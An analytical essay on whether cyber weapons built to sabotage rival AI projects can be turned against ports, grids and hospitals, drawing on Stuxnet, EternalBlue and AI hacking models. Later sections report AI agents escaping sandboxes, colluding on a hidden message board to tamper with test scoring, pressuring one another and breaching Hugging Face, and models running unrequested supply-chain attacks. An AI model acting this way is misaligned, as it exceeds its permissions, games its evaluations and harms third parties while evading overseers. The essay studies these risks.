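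Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair flaws. The Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* points out that attack and defence require similar skills. In a 2025 US government contest, AI systems found most of the flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 68% of them. Maschmeyer expects AI to help attackers map networks and control large operations, but he also expects it to help defenders detect them. He therefore thinks the trade-offs he describes will probably remain.

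Bahrami and colleagues accept that AI helps both sides but expect attackers to benefit more for now. An attacker chooses the time and needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything. Attackers can also run AI without restrictions or records, whereas defenders have to satisfy procurement and compliance rules, and institutions have not yet agreed on how to respond. The argument is persuasive for hospitals and small utilities, which repair their systems slowly, but less so for a company that builds the best AI and can use it on its own code before anyone else has access. If so, AI may make threats against ordinary infrastructure more believable than threats against a leading AI project.

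The evidence from 2026 supports only part of Bahrami and colleagues' case. Anthropic reported in February that one of its models had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used software, so the flaws that exploits rely on are becoming easier to find. But Bahrami and colleagues say that no complete example of a strategic cyber campaign run with AI is publicly known. Most of the cases they describe involve spying, preparing attacks or supporting military operations, and none shows a government conceding because of an AI-enabled threat. The lead authors also work for Dreadnode and Cisco, which have a commercial interest in AI security.

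Some argue that cyber coercion will become effective once AI has made cyber weapons reliable and replaceable. But a victim also has to believe that complying will keep it safe, and an endless supply of exploits may make that harder to believe. Suppose A threatens B with a harm of 100 unless B gives up something worth 20 to B. AI raises the chance of harm after refusal to 60%, but B thinks there is a 45% chance that A will attack or make another demand even if B complies. Conceding then lowers B's expected harm from 60 to 45, a gain of 15, which is less than the 20 it would give up. A could promise to remove its access to B's systems, but B could not check that A had removed it all, or that A's AI would not find another way in a week later.

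## Whether tools built against AI projects work against other targets

An AI system that could find a new way into a rival's data centre every week could presumably look for ways into the rival's ports and banks too. Tools that people build by hand may be less adaptable. Code written to ruin a training run would not disable a port's cranes, and a plan of one building's cooling pipes is little help in attacking another building. A capability to disable AI projects is therefore a more general instrument of coercion when more of its parts work against other targets.

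### The parts of an arsenal

Suppose A has spent two years preparing to disable B's largest AI data centre. A then gets into a dispute with B over fishing rights and wants to threaten B's main container port instead. Only some of A's preparations would help.

| What A has prepared | How far it carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the data centre's network | A little | It reaches only systems linked to that network, though a contractor who serves both sites might provide a way into the port. |
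| Exploits for common software | Very far, until the victim repairs the flaw | The port's staff use many of the same phones, servers and office programs. |
| Attacks on power and cooling | Fairly far | A few manufacturers supply the controls for many kinds of site, but each site sets them up differently. |
| Tampering with training runs | Not to the port, but partly to other AI developers | The port trains no models, and other developers use different code and checks. |
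| Detailed knowledge of the data centre | Hardly at all | The port has a different layout, different equipment and different staff. |
| Missiles and drones | Almost completely, within their range | They need a new location and perhaps a different warhead. |
| The staff and AI systems behind all of these | Very far | Their skills are general, but they still have to study the port. |

Some of these tools would work against other targets from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone, or in the office messaging program Slack, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A state that found an iPhone flaw to spy on AI researchers could also use it to spy on ministers and bankers who have iPhones.

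Weapons built for other targets have already been used against data centres, as when Iran attacked Amazon's in the Gulf with its existing missiles and drones.

### Stuxnet's target restriction

Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, is the best-documented example of a weapon built for one target. Before changing anything, it checked that it had reached the right kind of machinery. The security company Symantec found that it required:

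- a particular type of Siemens industrial controller and communications module;
- motor drives from at least one of two manufacturers, one based in Finland and the other in Tehran;
- motors running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, which is unusually fast.

Symantec said that a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was unlikely to be the target. Where Stuxnet found a match, it changed the motors' speed for short periods over several months.

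These checks limited the damage but did not stop the worm from spreading. The attackers started with five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries.

Contractors probably carried Stuxnet beyond Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant, according to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). They took infected laptops to their other clients, whose own contractors spread the worm further. The attackers seem to have accepted this. An early version, analysed in Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, could spread only through engineers' project files, but later versions had several ways of spreading.

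Computers infected with Stuxnet also reported back to the attackers. Langner thinks the attackers could have used these reports to learn about the contractors, the contractors' other clients, and perhaps secret nuclear sites. A tool restricted to one target can therefore avoid physical damage elsewhere while still giving its holder access to thousands of other networks. According to Langner, the attackers also had no way to disable Stuxnet on controllers it had already infected.

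The damage at Natanz is less certain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation. Iran's centrifuges broke at rates of up to 10% a year anyway, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the same months, though it stayed far below what the machines could have produced.

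Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of motor drive that Stuxnet looked for. One large section of the plant showed no obvious damage, and they suggest that its equipment may not have matched. If so, the restriction meant to spare other sites also spared part of Natanz. A tool built against an AI project could likewise miss its target whenever the developer changed its hardware.

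Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years. He thinks its makers deliberately limited the damage. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges as well as the 4,000 it was running, so destroying every running machine at once would not have caused a longer delay, and it would have revealed the attack to Iran.

### Which parts of Stuxnet reappeared

Stuxnet shared parts with other tools, but none of those parts had anything to do with centrifuges. Kaspersky Lab's *Resource 207* (2012) reports that the 2009 version of Stuxnet used a component originally from Flame, a large spying program, to spread through USB drives. The spreading code was identical in the two programs. Stuxnet's makers removed the component in 2010 and replaced it with new ones.

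Stuxnet also shared its platform with Duqu, a program built mainly to open a back door into computers and steal information. An earlier Kaspersky Lab analysis, *Duqu and Stuxnet Not the Only Malicious Programs*, describes this platform as "flexibly adaptable to specific targets".

This is strong evidence that a state can reuse the parts of a cyber weapon that get into computers and spread between them. It is weaker evidence that the state can reuse the parts that cause physical damage, because Flame and Duqu were for spying. It also shows that sabotage can use tools made for espionage, so a state that already spies on foreign governments and companies would have many of the tools it needed to attack an AI project.

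Langner divides an attack like Stuxnet into three layers, some more general than others. The attacker spreads through ordinary computers, takes control of industrial equipment, and then exploits a physical weakness, such as the fragility of a fast-spinning centrifuge. The physical weakness is found in one kind of plant, but many plants use the same computers and industrial controllers. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's target was highly specific while its tactics were "generic and can be used against other targets as well".

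He expects power stations, substations and chemical plants to be easier targets than Natanz. Only a handful of manufacturers supply the control systems for each industry, often in similar or identical configurations. An engineer who understands the controls at one power station can therefore use most of that knowledge at another with the same equipment. The power and cooling systems of an AI data centre presumably also use standard commercial products, so someone who learned to disable them would also learn something about disabling the same makes of equipment in hospitals and factories.

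The argument that a victim can quickly repair a flaw once it has seen the weapon is weaker for industrial equipment. Stuxnet took control of Siemens controllers by using legitimate features of the product, which the manufacturer could not simply remove. Langner thinks that protecting industrial sites after an open attack could take well over a year. An attacker could therefore demonstrate its weapon on a cooling system and still credibly threaten to strike again during that time, which would be much harder with a weapon that exploits a flaw in a phone.

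Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that a hostile country might use a modified version of Stuxnet to shut down large parts of a power grid. The hackers who later cut off power in Ukraine wrote their own code instead. They took longer to prepare their second attack than their first, even though both targeted the Ukrainian grid. The comparison is not exact because the second attack was more ambitious, but the standard equipment Langner described evidently did not make preparing it quick.

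### Tampering with calculations

Stuxnet is an imperfect precedent for sabotaging a training run because it worked by breaking spinning rotors, which a training run doesn't have. A closer precedent came to light only in 2026. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program, with components from 2005, that altered the results of high-precision calculations. The program also spread through the victim's computers so that a whole facility would produce the same wrong answers. An engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine would then find nothing suspicious.

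fast16 was as selective as Stuxnet. According to the Symantec researchers whom Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* cites, it targeted at least two programs that engineers used to simulate explosions. As a simulated nuclear weapon approached the point of explosion, fast16 replaced the real results with false ones that showed too little pressure inside the uranium core. It ignored other simulations. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that it acted only when the simulated material passed a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding weapon.

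Car makers use similar software to simulate crashes. An attacker could in principle have removed the density check from fast16 and used it against them, but false readings from a uranium core would not have made a car look safer or more dangerous. The attacker would have had to work out which wrong numbers a car engineer would believe.

An attacker who had learned to corrupt one company's training runs would face much the same difficulty again in corrupting a bank's risk model or a weather forecast. It could reuse its methods for hiding inside software and altering results, but it would have to learn what each new victim would overlook. A tool for corrupting training runs is therefore probably the narrowest of the cyber weapons that MAIM's proponents recommend, and it would be a poor choice for a state that wanted leverage over something else.

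### Nitro Zeus

A government can plan a broad cyberattack without reusing a weapon built for a narrow target. *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan if Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict*, a New York Times article by David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti (2016), revealed Nitro Zeus, a plan the United States had prepared in case nuclear diplomacy with Iran failed and led to a military conflict. The plan would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. At its height, the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars. It included placing hidden code in Iranian networks beforehand.

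The United States also considered a much narrower cyberattack on Fordow, a nuclear site inside a mountain. So American planners had a way to attack the nuclear programme itself and still prepared to attack the grid. They shelved Nitro Zeus after Iran and six other countries reached a nuclear agreement in 2015.

A dispute over superintelligence could easily lead a government to hide code in a rival's systems that have nothing to do with AI. A government preparing to sabotage a rival's data centre would have to consider how the rival might retaliate, and its military would want options for the war that might follow. Those options would include attacks on the rival's air defences and probably its grid. The code hidden in those systems to prepare for such attacks could outlast the dispute.

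But Nitro Zeus is only indirect evidence that tools carry over. The published accounts suggest that its planners put a great deal of work into gaining new access to new targets, and do not show that they adapted Stuxnet to attack the grid. The dispute led planners to widen the mission, and they then developed the tools for it. Restricting the code in each weapon would not have prevented this.

Nitro Zeus also did not coerce Iran, which could not give in to a secret threat. The plan seems to have been for use in a war. The evidence comes mainly from unnamed participants who spoke to journalists and the makers of the documentary *Zero Days*. It shows that a dispute about one dangerous technology led a state to prepare attacks on civilian infrastructure, but not that the state used those preparations to obtain concessions.

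### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Exploits for common software carry over much further than Stuxnet's centrifuge code, even when the holder does not want them to. EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing system of Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it for more than five years to gather intelligence, according to Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg (2017) in a Washington Post article, *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose. Then it did.*

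The NSA lost control of the exploit, and others put it to use within weeks:

- On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed the flaw.
- On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On 12 May the WannaCry worm began using it to spread, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.
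- On 27 June Russian military hackers released NotPetya, the malware that did so much damage in Ukraine. EternalBlue was one of the ways it moved from computer to computer.

*The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History* (Greenberg, 2018) gives damage estimates of $4 billion to $8 billion for WannaCry and, from the White House, $10 billion for NotPetya. Maschmeyer put Ukraine's loss from NotPetya at 0.5% of its economic output, which would be a little over half a billion dollars. If both NotPetya estimates are roughly right, around 95% of the damage was outside Ukraine, the country Russia was attacking.

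These totals overstate the harm EternalBlue did by itself. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and another leaked NSA exploit, so it would have done some damage without EternalBlue. Even so, EternalBlue worked in hospitals, shipping companies and government offices because they all used Windows, and it worked for North Korea and Russia as well as the United States. Stuxnet's centrifuge code would have been useless against almost all of those targets.

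Microsoft released its update two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya. An exploit can therefore remain useful long after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, if the holder uses it against people who are slow to install updates. AI companies probably install them faster than hospitals do. An exploit A developed to enter an AI laboratory might stop working there within days but go on working against hospitals for months. A might even have a new reason to attack hospitals, because they would be the only targets left for an expensive tool.

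The NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret for years also raises the question of when governments should disclose such flaws, but the three cases differ whatever the answer.

| Case | Original purpose | What carried over | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Damaging Iran's centrifuges | A platform shared with a spying tool, and tactics that others could copy | The code that damaged centrifuges |
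| Nitro Zeus | Preparing for a conflict over Iran's nuclear programme | The dispute, which led to plans against the grid and communications | Any particular weapon, as far as is publicly known |
| EternalBlue | Gathering intelligence | The exploit itself, which other states used | Nothing essential, until users installed the update |

### AI systems that can attack many kinds of network

Stuxnet's code contained a description of its target, but an AI system that carries out cyberattacks would need only an instruction. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an official who tells such a system to disrupt another country's elections and leaves it to work out which computers to attack. The official could name a data centre or a port instead without rebuilding anything.

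When that paper appeared in 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had used a fully autonomous system of this kind. Tests of AI models have since given better evidence of what such systems can do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10. The improvement could be luck. If two equally capable versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of them almost one time in five. But even three complete attacks are strong evidence that a model can carry out a long operation without a person guiding each step.

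The institute also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found newer models ahead of that trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a related series of software tasks from METR, another organization that tests AI models. Tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and more than seven times as long if it doubles every 4.2 months.

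These general-purpose models can attack the simulated network because they are good at programming and at carrying out long tasks. If AI capabilities tend to advance broadly, as MIRI argues, a state would struggle to train a model that was excellent at attacking AI laboratories but poor at attacking banks. Both kinds of attack would require the model to understand networks, passwords and software.

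A later result suggests that such a system might also attack targets it was not given. In September 2026 the institute reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with the company's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack against simulated targets outside its assignment. Such attacks reach victims through a supplier they trust. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. If a state used an AI system against a single data centre, the system might attack the data centre's suppliers and their other customers on the way, even if the state intended to hit only the data centre.

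Simulated networks have important limits as evidence, however. They usually have no staff trying to detect and remove the attacker, and a clumsy move that sets off an alarm costs the model nothing. This matters for repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time and can start afresh after each failure has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, since

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

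In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the other four attempts. A test network also has to contain a route to the end, but a real one may have no route that the model can find. Damaging a company's cooling system also requires knowledge of physical equipment that taking over its computers does not. The tests show that AI offence is general across ordinary networks, which is enough to support the judgement in the last row of the first table. They are much weaker evidence of how well AI could carry out an attack like Stuxnet.

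### Months of work on each target

Precise sabotage has so far required a great deal of work on each target. Symantec guessed that writing and testing Stuxnet took six months and five to ten main developers, not counting managers and testers. The developers would have needed the plant's designs and a copy of its control equipment. Langner thinks they must also have had a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty ones would have reacted differently. An AI system can write code faster than people can, but it would still need a centrifuge, or a very good simulation of one, to test an attack.

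This is the best reason to doubt that a state could quickly switch from attacking AI projects to attacking other targets. But it applies mainly to attacks that must be secret, precise and reliable, and a coercer may not need all three.

Secrecy seems to be the most expensive part of an attack. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. A state that wants its victim to know who is making a demand can save much of this money. In the table's example, A's first attack costs 100 and half of that goes on secrecy. The other figures are invented.

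| Cost | First data centre, in secret | Second data centre, in secret | Port, openly | Port, openly, with no earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that work in many places | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Getting into the network | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Studying and testing the target | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hiding the damage | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **30** | **50** |

Once A has prepared the first attack, it can attack the port openly for 30, which is less than it would pay to attack a second data centre in secret. Most of the saving comes from giving up secrecy. The general tools from the earlier work against the data centre save only 20.

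Reliability also matters less when there are many targets. Langner argues that an attacker can make up for a crude weapon by using it in many places at once. If A attacks 20 electrical substations and has a 30% chance of disabling each, it has a 76% chance of disabling at least five, which might be enough to cause a wider blackout. Against a single data centre, the same weapon would fail 70% of the time. The 76% figure assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all 20 substations have the same equipment, the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together, and having many targets will help A less.

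Precision is harder for a coercer to give up, because A has to be able to spare B if B complies. A crude tool might therefore work well for damaging other targets but poorly for making credible demands. A could reduce this problem by choosing attacks whose effects don't spread, such as shutting down the port's cranes, but it would then have to study the port more carefully.

AI might make the head start from earlier work less important. Suppose it halves the cost of general tools and of getting into networks, but not the cost of studying the target. An open attack on the port would then cost 25 with the earlier work and 35 without it, so the earlier work would save 10 instead of 20. A state with good AI systems could prepare to attack ports almost as cheaply without having prepared to attack a data centre first. If such a state promised to build cyber weapons only against AI projects, it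 would give up very little, because the systems that built those weapons could soon build weapons against other targets.

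## Which states and companies would hold the capacity

Once an AI system can attack many kinds of target, it matters a great deal who can give it orders. How much a holder could coerce others depends on what it could disable, who gives the order, what else it could reach, and who would know about an attack. The table gives the likely answers for each holder, including AI agents that attack without orders and governments that shut down AI at home.

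| Holder | What it could disable | Who gives the order | What else it could reach | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Foreign AI projects, by cyberattack or force | The president, or officials acting for him | Power grids, air defences and communications | A small cleared group and some members of Congress |
| Chinese agencies | Foreign AI projects, by the same means | Xi Jinping and senior military or security officials | American infrastructure that Chinese hackers have already entered | Very few people outside the leadership |
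| States behind in AI, such as Russia | Data centres and their suppliers, more easily than the best-guarded laboratories | The head of state or an intelligence service | Power grids, hospitals and companies | The attacker, and perhaps the victim later |
| AI companies | Other companies' networks | A few executives and engineers | Almost anything that runs common software | Staff who check the model's records |
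| AI agents without orders | Whatever they can get into | No person | Whatever else they can get into | Possibly nobody at first |
| Governments shutting down AI at home | AI services under their jurisdiction | A minister or president | Customers of those services, including foreign ones | Everyone who loses access, though perhaps not the real reason |

### The United States and China

The United States probably has the most ways to disable a foreign AI project. It has used cyberattacks to interfere with North Korean missile tests, and in a plan called Nitro Zeus it prepared to attack much of Iran's infrastructure over a dispute about one technology. It could also use missiles if cyberattacks failed.

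US Cyber Command carries out military cyberattacks, while the NSA spies on foreign networks. When the Pentagon set up Cyber Command in 2010, it put the NSA's director in charge of both, which was practical because spying on a network and sabotaging it require the same access. It also let one officer oversee both the spying on a foreign laboratory and an attack on it.

American policy has since made cyberattacks easier to order. A 2018 presidential directive let the defence secretary approve many operations without asking the president each time. That year the Pentagon also adopted a doctrine called "defend forward", under which its hackers disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, often inside foreign networks. Training an AI model is not hostile cyber activity, so sabotage under MAIM would stretch this doctrine, though perhaps not very far if officials expected the rival to use the model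 for hacking. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 added $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, evidently with China as the target, since the money is listed among funds for American forces in the Indo-Pacific.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to an article reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the order asks companies to let the government test their models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to give it access up to 30 days before a wider release. Participation is voluntary. In *Locked Down*, a commentary on government control of AI, Leicht argues that the order still makes the NSA very powerful in American AI policy, because the agency defines which models concern national security. He adds that the government plans to classify those decisions. The NSA can now learn what the best hacking models can do before almost anyone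 outside the companies that make them, though none of this shows that it uses the models it tests to attack anyone.

The NSA may already be using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the agency had the model. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with it, and most other organizations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems. Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Glasswing and Places Engineers Inside NSA* summarizes a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use the model. The NSA would not confirm whether the engineers had any part in offensive missions.

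These reports are striking because the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to get rid of Anthropic at the time. It had demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or to develop autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk". The government therefore depends on private firms for some of its best tools, and those firms can try to limit how it uses them. But neither of the limits Axios describes would prevent the government from sabotaging a foreign AI project.

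China also has a military and a civilian force for such work. In April 2024 it created a Cyberspace Force that answers directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, runs its own operations and pays private companies to carry out some of them. Since 2021 China has also required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to the government within two days, so its agencies may learn of a flaw before most users can fix it.

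The best evidence of what else China could reach is a February 2024 warning from American agencies that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had hidden itself in the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, China already has access it could use to threaten targets unrelated to AI, and it did not need a programme against AI projects to get it.

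Neither country has publicly shown that it can ruin the other's training runs, which the narrow form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require. Their ability to threaten infrastructure is better established.

### States that can sabotage but not compete

Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, but its hackers have cut off power in Ukraine and spread NotPetya around the world. Sabotaging a leading AI project directly would probably be harder. Russia might have more success attacking the project's power supply, its contractors or a data centre abroad.

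A state in this position has less to lose under MAIM. Suppose that delaying an American AI project is worth 20 to Russia. If the United States responded by destroying every large AI data centre in Russia, Russia might lose only 5. To deter the attack, the United States would also have to threaten non-AI losses of more than 15. China might lose 100 from the same response, which would be enough to deter it without any further threat. Threats between China and the United States might therefore stay limited to AI projects in cases where threats between Russia and the United States could not.

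Russia would also have a reason to make demands about other things. For example, it could offer to leave American data centres alone in return for an end to sanctions. Iran, which has no leading AI project either, made a comparable threat in the Gulf.

Russia has reasons to show some restraint. It can't steal a model from a project it has ruined, and the United States could retaliate in many ways. Russia would also struggle to make a threat of a precise attack believable after losing control of NotPetya, and it would have to give up some of its usual secrecy to make a demand.

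Better AI would help such states even if they could not build it themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as good at hacking as its own. Leicht points out that users can train the safeguards out of an open-source model. Russia could then run the model on its own computers, where no company could see how it was being used or withdraw access.

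### AI companies and their restricted models

An AI company's best model may be among the most capable hacking tools in existence, and the company may be the only one with access to the full version. But the company has no missiles, and breaking into a rival's network would be a crime in most countries.

Anthropic sells some of its models in two forms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable includes software that blocks requests to write exploits or to test a network by attacking it. Anthropic therefore decides which customers may use the model's offensive abilities. Someone at Anthropic with authority to run the model without the blocking software would not need permission from a customer or a government.

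Access to these models changed repeatedly in 2026:

- In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organizations also received access.
- Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join.
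- Mythos 5.1 initially went only to selected American organizations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.
- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September for defensive tasks such as reviewing code. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it would not write exploits, though approved users of a programme called Daybreak would eventually get more of its abilities.
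- By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The full version of Astra went first to a small group that included the US government and companies OpenAI had already approved, according to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The post also describes how members of a group on Discord, a chat service, got past Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview by guessing its web address with the help of a contractor's access. Such people would not have the model itself, so the company could cut them off once it noticed, but until then they too would hold part of the capacity.

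Governments received very different treatment. In April, OpenAI briefed American agencies and America's Five Eyes allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) on a cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). One source said that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. In August, OpenAI offered a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By December, verified cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

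America's allies had less reliable access. British intelligence could use Mythos Preview through the UK AI Security Institute, but Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, then included it again for Mythos 5.2. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it could not have access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* connects this with American export restrictions. A government that relies on such a model to find flaws in its hospitals' computers could become more vulnerable if it lost access. Neither case shows that the United States demanded anything in return.

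The companies say their purpose is defence. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days. A similar review had once taken a larger team several months.

A list of unrepaired flaws would be useful to an attacker too. Anthropic has not published how serious the 129,000 flaws were or how many of them users have repaired. If only 1% were both serious and unrepaired, anyone with the full list would have 1,290 places to start looking for exploits. But many organizations found these flaws by checking their own software, and a single company or agency might not see them all. Babu reports for Reuters that Anthropic's agreements originally restricted what partners could share because some partners feared becoming targets.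 Anthropic later let them share findings with other companies and government agencies.

Sharing Mythos also limits Anthropic's own power, because Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI, can use the model to repair flaws that Anthropic might otherwise exploit. A company that wanted to sabotage its rivals would be unlikely to help them find their weaknesses. However, OpenAI was not among the named launch partners, and a later model could find flaws that companies using Mythos had not repaired.

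Anthropic might find out if a customer misused Mythos, because by default it keeps customers' data for 30 days to monitor safety. Some approved customers may keep existing arrangements under which Anthropic stores nothing. Outsiders would find it harder to learn of misuse by Anthropic itself, because the company runs the monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI did not even know that its own models were attacking someone.

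### The attack that nobody ordered

That month, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The tests had fewer safeguards than its public models, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents escaped those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and data for other developers. They took control of some of its servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI describes these as actions "that no human directed".

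METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, separately investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) followed a total of six days' work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the tests. About 700 of them, or 58%, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

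The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick or tamper with the scoring. Other reasons included finding answers to particular tasks and obtaining credentials. Many agents had misunderstood the scoring and already had the answer they needed. OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their results, so a human planner who understood the test would have had no reason to order it.

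The agents did give one another instructions, however. One told the others to wait while it prepared to copy data, and they waited. Another paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. A fellow agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI held the capacity, because it owned the agents and had chosen the tests, but the agents decided to attack.

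OpenAI also took a long time to understand what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but that the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious it was. The main intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

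For nine days, then, OpenAI could have sincerely denied attacking anyone. If its agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, China might reasonably have suspected the US government and rejected the denial. A state that had ordered such an attack could also blame runaway agents, and the Hugging Face breach would make that excuse more believable.

An agent that ignores its orders is less useful for coercion, because the target gains less by conceding if the coercer's agents may attack anyway. The coercer could threaten to release agents it cannot control, but it would also risk harm to itself. OpenAI faced this risk when its agents gained full administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

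Greenblatt notes that the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, and did not cover the full extent of the damage or OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI had set the agents to attack software, given them extremely hard tasks and reduced their safeguards, so the breach is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do the same. It is more relevant to a sabotage force, because a government would have to give its agents the same kind of work and might remove the same safeguards.

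Later models may be easier to control. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. Even at a rate of 3.1%, if 1,200 agents each faced such a scenario once, about 37 would go outside their sandboxes, and any of them might recruit others.

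### Shutting down AI at home

If a government can order an AI company to stop, it does not need to hack the company. The United States came close to giving such an order on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

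About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some trusted American users to use Mythos 5 again. They included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

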